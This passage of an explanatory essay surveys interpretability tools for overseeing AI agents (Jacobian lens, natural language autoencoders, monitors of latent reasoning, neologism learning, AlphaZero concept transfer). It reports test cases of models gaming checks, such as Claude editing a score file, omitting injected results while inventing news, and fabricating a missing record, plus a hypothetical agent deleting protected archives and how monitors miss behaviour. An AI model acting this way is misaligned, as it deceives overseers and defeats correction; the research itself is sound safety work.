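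The main result is that little of the activation is involved. The team split the model's representation of a concept into a part built from these word patterns and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, while they replaced one of the two parts with the matching part from a different sport.

| Part replaced | Share of the representation | New concept among the model's five likeliest answers |
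|---|---|---|
| Built from word patterns | 6–7% | 59% of trials |
| Everything else | about 93% | 5% of trials |

The shares are of variance, which measures how much the numbers differ from one concept to another. The remainder's effect on the answer fell to zero when the team also stopped the remainder from feeding back into the word patterns.

About 25 word patterns were active above chance at any one layer and token. Specifying which 25, from a vocabulary of 100,000, takes about 330 bits. That is 20 times what one token can carry, but only half a percent of the 65,536 bits in a whole activation. The estimate ignores how strongly each pattern is active and treats the words as unrelated, although they usually come in clusters such as "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at once, even across all the middle layers combined.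 A model could therefore write more than it does, but that gap is far smaller than the one between a token and a whole activation.

Much of the remainder appears to be routine, such as grammar and keeping track of position. The model can use this information without being able to report it at that moment. When it continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines at about the right length. Yet no numbers appeared on the list, and swapping the number patterns had no effect. When the team asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". A question can make information reportable that wasn't before, so an owner has reason to ask an agent about its work as well as read its report.

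### What the lens found in agents

Some of what models leave unwritten would matter a great deal to an overseer. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared on the list. In another test, Opus 4.5 received invented search results claiming that Anthropic had shut down a research team. Its answer didn't mention these results and reported other, made-up news. While it read the results, the list included "fake", "injection" and "fraud".

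Like the owner's half-page report, that answer gave no sign that anything was missing. But the lens would have helped less with the backup. Although it might have shown "old" and "delete" while the agent chose its command, it could not have shown the seven-year rule, because the agent didn't know about it.

Gurnee and colleagues list other limits. The lens gives single tokens, so a reader has to guess that "prompt" and "injection" belong together. It also doesn't show how the words relate, so "delete", "backup" and "safe" could mean that the agent thinks the deletion is safe or that it wants to keep the backup safe. Some lists make no sense. A well-practised harmful habit might bypass the word patterns, as the line breaks did. The team therefore doesn't think the lens is enough to monitor a model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced code and a demonstration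 on openly available models, so outsiders can test the findings. Other tools describe activations in whole sentences.

### Monitoring with and without written reasoning

When a model reasons in its activations instead of in text, a monitor can no longer read the reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues measured how much this matters for one behaviour. They gave models questions with a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think", and a monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer. They knew whether it had because they had also asked each question without the hint.

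They scored each monitor by how often it would rate a randomly chosen case where the model relied on the hint above a randomly chosen case where the model did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect monitor would score 1. The values in the table are calculated from the averages they published.

| Model's reasoning | What the monitor uses | Maths | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.68 |
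| Written | Activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Latent (CODI) | Answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Latent (CODI) | Latent steps turned into words | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Latent (CODI) | Activations | 0.90 | 0.91 |

In maths, written reasoning helped show when a model had relied on the hint, because the model would often work out one number and then give another. This happened in 79 percent of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and in 4 percent of the others. On common-sense questions, a model can find a plausible argument for almost any option, so the reasoning usually fitted the answer and revealed little. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and access to the activations matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent.

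The finding is narrow because the study used only one small model, which the researchers had trained to rely on hints, and one kind of hint. On a different set of common-sense questions, the score for CODI's activations fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and the score for SIM-CoT's fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The monitors that used activations had also been trained on many labelled examples of the behaviour they were meant to detect, and each gives a single score for that behaviour. Someone reading written reasoning can notice a problem nobody thought to look for. If the backup agent had written "the archives from 2021 are the largest, so I'll remove those first", the owner would have recognised the mistake immediately. To catch it from activations, someone would have needed to train a monitor to detect agents deleting records a firm must keep.

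Written reasoning can also become less informative while it stays in English. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable. In general, this can happen because a more capable model needs to write less down. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the word patterns in Sonnet 4.5, its maths suffered much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. The model had done work in writing that it would otherwise have done internally. Conversely, a model that can do more steps internally should have less need to write them down. A stronger backup agent might compare deleting, moving and compressing the archives before writing anything, and its trace would contain only "Disk full. Removing old archives."

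## Translating activations into English

If the backup agent's trace contains only "Disk full. Removing old archives.", the Jacobian lens can add a list of single words from the activations behind it, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can add whole sentences. One model in an NLA turns an activation into an English description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The second model can only guess at what the description leaves out, so how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original directly tests how much English can carry about a model's state.

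Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one at about the same time.

### Activation oracles

Earlier tools, such as activation oracles, needed a question. An activation oracle is a language model that receives an activation and a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer. For example, they ask a model to bring quantum mechanics into its next reply, take an activation from that conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the model will do.

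Researchers rarely know the correct answers to the questions they most want to ask, such as why a model made a particular choice. An oracle can also build a false answer around the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. Simple rewordings of a question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10 points in either direction. The owner of the accounting firm would also have had to think of asking about old records, whereas an NLA needs neither a question nor known answers.

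### The round trip

An NLA uses three copies of the same language model. For each activation, the process has four steps:

1. The target model, which is the one under study, reads a text. Software copies its activation at one layer and one token and scales it to a standard length. The layer is usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The second copy, called the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The activation takes the place of one of the prompt's tokens. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, less than 500 tokens in all.
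3. The third copy, called the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the chosen one. It reads the description, but not the original text, and produces a new list of numbers.
4. Software measures the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. The average over many activations is the reconstruction loss:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Unmodified copies can't do this, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a "warm start", in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus saw only the text,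 so the summaries were guesses about the target model's state.

After the warm start, the verbalizer trains with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of one activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a closer reconstruction. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, with the original activation as the correct answer. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

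The loss does not require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

### What 75 percent of the variance costs in bits

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after training. An outsider who tested the public versions on new data got 0.712, according to *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*.

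Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the fewest bits that can describe a quantity to a given accuracy. For a quantity with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a variance of σ² and an allowed squared error of D, the minimum is:

R = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

At an FVE of 0.75, the remaining error is a quarter of the variance, so R = ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit per number. If all 4,096 numbers in an activation varied equally and independently, the description would need at least 4,096 bits, or about 800 words of English at 5 bits a word. NLA descriptions are much shorter than that.

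The numbers must therefore vary together, with most of the variance in far fewer directions than there are numbers. Suppose 100 independent directions shared 80 percent of the variance equally. Describing each with 2 bits would leave a sixteenth of their variance unexplained, so the FVE would be 0.8 × 15/16 = 0.75 even if all the other directions were ignored. The description would take 200 bits, or about 40 words.

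*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) suggests that real activations are closer to this second case. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. Those tokens carry at most about 200 bits, and the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.64.

So a few paragraphs of English can account for most of what makes one activation differ from another. But the 12-token result makes this less impressive, because much of the variance seems to reflect words the owner could read in the trace anyway. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* similarly reports that the last paragraph of a description usually deals with the most recent token, and that removing it ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other paragraphs makes almost no difference.

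Variance is also a poor guide to importance. In the Jacobian lens experiments, a small part of a concept's representation largely determined what the model reported. The quarter of the variance that an NLA fails to reconstruct could include the agent's reason for deleting the archives.

### Descriptions that led somewhere

Some of the best evidence comes from changing a description and watching what the target model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In that description, the team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two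 results to the model's activation at the line break.

The edit worked about half the time, and the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The experiment shows that the description had captured something that influenced the rhyme. It also used English to change a model's activations, which makes the reconstructor a rough channel from person to AI.

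In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested where to look for the cause. The team suspected faulty training data and confirmed it by finding examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

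NLAs also helped an AI auditor find the hidden cause of a model's odd habits. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. This produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without seeing the training data, the auditor found the common cause in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 percent without one.

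That is a clear improvement, although the auditor still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts. The NLA helped it find what connected the odd habits, but not significantly more of the habits themselves. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about individual habits but not about the reward models behind them.

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that a model had recognised a test without saying so in its output. The descriptions contained such signs in 16 percent of one set of tests for destructive coding and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that the same pattern would appear if the activations merely registered artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. The experiments show that the descriptions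 reflect some difference between tests and real use, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

### Invented details

The rabbit description also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Such inventions, called confabulations, are common. When the NLA for Opus 4.6 described texts, 64 percent of its claims about the general theme were right, but 28 percent of those about particular people or things and 24 percent about details. Its false claims were usually still on topic. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, it named a real chronicle that the text didn't mention.

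In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) separately measured the usefulness and truth of descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. To measure usefulness, they gave an AI judge only the description and asked it to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates. To measure truth, they had a judge compare each claim in the description with the source text.

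| Target model | Correct continuation picked | Claims that the text contradicted or didn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions nearly always contained the log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits needed to pick one of ten continuations, but at least three-quarters of their claims had no basis in the text. One source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two contain fragments of the right spelling, so they could help a reconstructor even though they would mislead a person.

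Researchers disagree about whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant in Anthropic's models. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three smaller models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the reconstructions improved. The difference may come from the size of the models or the judges' standards.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* helps explain how false text survives. The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 rounds, because a sentence that never changes uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor. When the researchers instead had Claude fill the summaries with false statements related to each text, the falsehoods stayed. The finished NLA reached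 an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible.

The false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which explains part of the score. The falsehoods may also have followed a pattern. If a verbalizer described a bakery whenever the text was about backups, the reconstructor could learn that "bakery" stands for "backup", but a person reading the description would think the text was about a bakery.

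### Identifying an activation and describing it

Someone who uses an NLA for oversight needs to tell true descriptions of an activation from false ones. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether the descriptions make this possible, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations. The reconstructor was the judge instead of a person. It turned each candidate description into an activation and picked the description whose activation was closest to the original. This should favour the NLA, since the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and could compare its results with the real activation, which a person can't do.

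The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then had another model change one, two or four claims in the right description, such as "trademark" to "copyright" in one conversation, and keep everything else almost word for word. The original description won only 56 to 64 percent of these comparisons, where guessing would win half. It won 60 percent against descriptions with one false claim, and the margin of error included 50 percent.

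The judge could pick the right activation out of 40 in 95 percent of cases, which conveys about 4.8 of a possible 5.3 bits if its mistakes are evenly spread. Choosing between a true and a false version with 60 percent accuracy conveys only about 0.03 of a possible 1 bit.

The reconstructor's output typically pointed about 22 degrees away from the true activation. The table gives the average increase in this angle after a change to the description.

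| Change to the description | Extra error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false, with nearly the same wording | 0.06° |
| The same claims, lightly reworded | 1.78° |
| Replaced with the description of another conversation | 23.86° |

A harmless change of wording therefore disturbed the reconstruction about 30 times as much as a falsehood did. But rewording by an outside model usually did little damage, so this NLA's score doesn't seem to depend on a private code between its two halves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French.

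Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, but Lek and colleagues found no support for 93 percent of the claims in descriptions from Anthropic's released NLA for the same model. Some of the comparisons behind the main result may therefore have been between two false descriptions, and no judge could have done better than chance on those. The test also covered only claims that someone could check against the conversation. Nobody has shown whether NLAs are more or less accurate on claims about a model's plans, which matter more for oversight and are much harder to check.

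Šekrst and Geld make the same distinction in general terms. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation without explaining what that activation does. Similarly, an invoice number identifies one invoice among thousands but doesn't give the amount.

They compare NLAs with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, which used the same kind of swap as the one between "spider" and "ant". When researchers replaced an internal pattern that seemed to stand for Texas with one for California, the model's answer for the capital of the state containing Dallas changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This check could have exposed a wrong explanation. Reconstruction doesn't test an explanation against the model's behavior, because it only compares one list of numbers with another.

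A high FVE therefore shows that the descriptions, together with what the reconstructor learned in training, contain enough information to approximately reconstruct the original activations. It doesn't show that any particular sentence is true, or that the model used the information the sentence mentions. The rabbit edit goes further than reconstruction because it tests an effect on the model's behaviour, but someone has to design and run such a test for each claim that matters.

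### Training the model and not the reader

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction got worse for only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. That figure is a lower bound because the test often misses claims that matter. Much of the missing detail also seemed to be absent from the activation itself, in which case a better verbalizer couldn't have recovered it.

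Private codes appeared when Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor learned to depend on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor recovered much less from the same wording, so the two halves of each NLA had developed a private convention. Such codes haven't appeared in tests of larger NLAs, but the training objective doesn't prevent them.

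Dingeto's remedy trains the target model alongside small predictors that must read chosen facts from its activations, so the model learns to keep those facts easy to extract. In the artificial scenes, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, NLAs stated the chosen content correctly only 44 to 46 percent of the time. But a simple detector, trained independently to read the activation directly, ranked the NLA's true claims above its false ones in 96 percent of comparisons, up from 82 percent without the remedy. Any loss in the model's ability to predict text was too small to measure reliably.

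The detector gives an overseer something to check the English against, but the developer has to choose the facts in advance. On Pythia, the only facts used were whether particular words appeared in the text. For the backup agent, the developer would have had to decide before training that "records the law protects" should stay readable. Having to choose in advance gives up the main attraction of an NLA, which is that it can reveal something nobody thought to ask about.

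### Better descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing kept the target model, Qwen3-8B, fixed and improved the NLA. They first built tests that resemble an auditor's work. In one, a required tool was broken, and they kept the cases in which Qwen made up the missing record and didn't admit it. The NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations at that point sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which could have alerted an auditor to the false report.

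The improved NLA differs from the original in three ways. The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, and it also receives a summary of activations from earlier tokens. For a short period at the end of training, another AI model rewards verifiably true claims and penalises false ones. The new NLA did better on most tests, and its claims about the text were substantially more accurate. When the researchers applied the truth reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly because they became vague.

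The NLA hardly improved at inferring a blogger's age or detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, perhaps because the activations contain too little of that information. Longer training even made some results worse while the reconstructions continued to improve. For example, the descriptions less often named a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem. FVE is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training.

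In another of their tests, Qwen3-8B judged some properties of a text, such as a book's historical period, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions evidently brought out information that Qwen had but couldn't readily report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone. An overseer may therefore sometimes learn as much by having a capable AI assistant read the trace as by translating activations.

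Lek and colleagues changed the reward instead. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west with equal probability. A description that narrows this to "east or west" supplies 1 bit, but it earns nothing under the usual reward because it doesn't improve the reconstructor's best single guess. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the copy narrows the direction to north or east, "east or west" then identifies it as east. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but it doesn't reward truth directly either.

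### Reading the translations

Even perfect descriptions would take time to read. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. At one token per word, the 30,000-word trace of the backup job would produce 15 million words from a single layer, and the owner would need more than 1,000 hours to read them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because it takes too much computing. An AI model could search the descriptions for anything unusual, but the owner would then have to rely on that model as well as the verbalizer.

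People who use NLAs therefore translate selected passages and look for themes that recur over several tokens, since repeated claims are more often true. For the backup job, the obvious choice is the passage just before the `find` command. If the descriptions there repeatedly mentioned moving the archives to another disk, the owner would have a reason to ask the agent why it hadn't done so. This works only if the owner already suspects that the deletion matters.

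To cover a whole transcript, Bazzani and Mossing propose averaging the activations over each stretch of text and translating the average. With stretches of 256 tokens and descriptions of 150 tokens, the backup trace would need about 118 descriptions, which the owner could read in an hour and a quarter. Averaging can strengthen a signal that lasts for the whole stretch. In their tests, it strengthened the signal of a made-up record until the stretch became longer than the record. But averaging weakens a signal that appears at only one or two tokens, and the choice between deleting the archives and moving them could be that brief.

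## Concepts that people have no word for

An NLA is also limited by describing activations in existing English, which only has words for things people have needed to talk about. More reading time would not remove this limit. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws the problem as two overlapping circles, H for the concepts people have and M for the concepts a machine has. People and the machine can use the same word for a concept in the overlap. Outside the overlap are concepts that only people have (H − M) and concepts that only the machine has (M − H).

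The backup agent lacked only a fact, the seven-year rule. It already had the concept of a retention period, so one sentence would have been enough. A receiver that lacks the concept cannot understand the sentence.

The usual example of M − H is a move in the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished him and the commentators. A Go board has 361 points, so naming the move took at most log₂ 361, or about 8.5 bits, and everyone watching received that information at once. They lacked the pattern in the position that made the move good, assuming AlphaGo had recognised a general one. A faster channel could also have sent them AlphaGo's activations, but that would not have helped them understand the move. They were in the same situation as Conitzer's ants, except that people can sometimes learn the missing concept.

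### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words, called neologisms, to communicate with machines, as they do with each other. "Doomscrolling", for example, caught on because it named something common that had taken a phrase to describe.

A word is useful when it has the right amount of detail. A complete list of a network's calculations is exact but too detailed for anyone to use. The statement that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, "doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is easy to understand but too vague for anyone to predict a move from it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want words between these extremes that people can combine with the rest of the language.

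A new name can also keep people from assuming they already understand a concept. In 2017, OpenAI found a single number inside a model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The three researchers would write sentiment with a small M, as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs from the human one. The word "manipulation" on the Jacobian lens's list calls for the same caution, because it is a human word for a pattern in a machine.

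Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept the objection that people can describe anything in existing words if they take long enough, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, English would have no "houseboat" or "courthouse". Their title claims that the existing vocabulary makes understanding impossible, but they show only that it is inconvenient.

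But inconvenience matters to a reader with limited time. Suppose a concept takes 250 words to explain and an agent needs it 20 times a day. Repeating the explanation would take 5,000 words, most of the 5,760 that an owner of ten agents has time to read from each one. If the concept had a name, the agent could explain it once in 250 words and use one word each time after that. This saves words only after the owner has learned the concept, which takes more than coining a word.

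Others expect the gap to close by itself as models grow, because models already use language much more like people do. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that machines with superhuman abilities will widen it, since those abilities are by definition things people don't yet know how to do. That doesn't quite follow, because a machine could beat people by applying familiar concepts to far more cases.

### Teaching a model a new word

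Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed a way to add words to a language model, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested it more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (October 2025). For each token it reads, a language model first looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new token, give it the embedding of an unrelated word as a starting point, and then adjust only those numbers, so the model behaves as before whenever the new word is absent.

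A training request might be "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Each request comes with one answer that shows the concept and one ordinary answer that doesn't. The word's meaning comes entirely from these examples. Training looks for the embedding E that minimises an average loss:

min over E of the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

Here x is the request, y⁺ is the answer that shows the concept, and y⁻ is the ordinary answer. The loss L falls as the model gives y⁺ more probability, both in absolute terms and relative to y⁻.

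The team taught seven concepts to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, using 700 questions with three samples of each. They then tried each word on 100 new questions and calculated how much it narrowed the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers. For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged about two sentences, which closed 98 percent of the gap.

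The other columns in the table show what happened when the team replaced the new word with Gemma's own account of it.

| Concept | New word | Description in English | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
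| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma could often describe the new words without having been given definitions. It described answers of the "wrong" kind as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To get fuller descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the replies into one instruction. They then gave Gemma the instruction in place of the new word and measured whether its answers changed in the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

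This is a better test than an NLA's reconstruction score because it checks whether the description affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that the description is accurate. The instruction for "wrong answers" scored 127 percent, and it told Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters, or to include misspellings. Such replies are wrong, but someone who read the instruction would think the word meant gibberish, when the training examples only had to be incorrect.

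### Synonyms that work only for machines

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the "single sentence" word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median from 37 sentences to 4 on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the new word. When asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma gave a recipe of a few single words, such as "Mascarpone" and "Coffee". The team calls "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has the same effect on machines.

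The label may be a little strong, because a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should lack something. Many of the other synonyms seem to reflect the words whose embeddings the team used as starting points. The embedding of the word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of the one for "single", and the word's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which had almost no effect. The word for short answers started from "accurate" and produced "exact" and "precise". So a model's account of a new word can describe the word its embedding started from and miss the meaning it gained in training.

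The effect of "lack" is still unexplained. Adding an odd request isn't enough to cause it, since asking for "a record answer", another of Gemma's suggestions, didn't shorten the answers at all. If such words are common, a person could read an instruction to an agent, find it harmless or meaningless, and not expect its effect.

The seven concepts all have ordinary English names, so these experiments mainly show that a new word can convey a human concept to a machine. One further concept came closer to M − H. The team trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to its own reference answer, a property that people can't easily see. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent with five examples in the prompt. When the concept was just short answers, the examples worked better, at 92 percent compared with 74 percent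 for the new word.

The team also asked for answers that were short, full of numbers and probable at the same time. The new words achieved an overall score of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for examples, so the words can be combined to some extent. But even if a word steers Gemma, a person still doesn't know what makes an answer probable according to Gemini, and the experiments didn't include human learners.

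### How AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has but people don't, and taught them to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search explores how the game might continue. It never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations.

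They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations, and searched for useful directions in four steps:

1. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had probably learned something there that the weaker one hadn't.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from its search. They then looked for a list of numbers v, as close to all zeros as possible, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every step.
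3. They looked for other positions where v separated good lines from bad ones, and used these as puzzles. An early version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20 percent of the puzzles, trained on some of them. If it then did better on the rest, the concept was teachable.
4. They tried to rebuild v from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match however many patterns they used.

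Step 2 can be written as:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred line and a worse line, respectively. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

The 20 percent limit in step 3 eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the novelty test in step 4 eliminated 27.1 percent of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both.

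Novelty is harder to establish. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that grandmasters' games lack, but a direction isn't necessarily a concept. Grandmasters may also know an idea but avoid playing it, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent, so it would be missing from records of human games.

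The four grandmasters in the study had all won world championship titles. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and afterward tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. Each grandmaster had a different set of concepts so that the study could cover more concepts.

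| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 points |

The published table lists the fourth grandmaster's second score as 7 of 15, but the listed gain of 6 percentage points matches 7 of 16. Together, the four grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

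In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the shelter around Black's king, which later made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson, and two of four afterwards.

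Chess has a name for every part of that plan but not for the combination. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept in words but admitted that they might not have captured it. The grandmaster apparently learned some of it anyway, from very little information. If a player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, a line of ten moves carries at most 49 bits, so the lines for four puzzles carry fewer than 200, about as much as 40 words of English. The moves were useful because the grandmaster had studied chess for decades, and a beginner would have learned almost nothing from them.

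### How far to trust the gains

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would leave almost no doubt that the gain was real. But whole-number changes that fit those counts and that average must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The counts alone are also a reason for caution, because if rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more rises among the ten scores that changed would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time.

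A larger problem is that the paper describes no comparison group. The grandmasters may have done better on the second set because they had practised, or because they now knew that the answers tended to look strange. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, but think top players are less prone to it because they already look for unusual moves. Their test on the early version of AlphaZero did include a comparison, and training on puzzles chosen for a concept worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions in the same way. Recruiting four more world champions would have been difficult, though, and Schut and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

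Chess is also an unusually favourable subject because moves are easy to check. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, but players can test AlphaZero's move for themselves against strong opponents or other programs. If an agent had an unfamiliar concept of which records were safe to delete, its owner would have no such quick test and might discover a mistake only years later, when someone asked for a deleted file.

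Many more people have learned from machines in Go. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), human players have improved since AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies. This is evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system without anyone extracting its concepts. But a player can copy a good move without understanding the reason for it, and someone overseeing an agent needs to know the reason.

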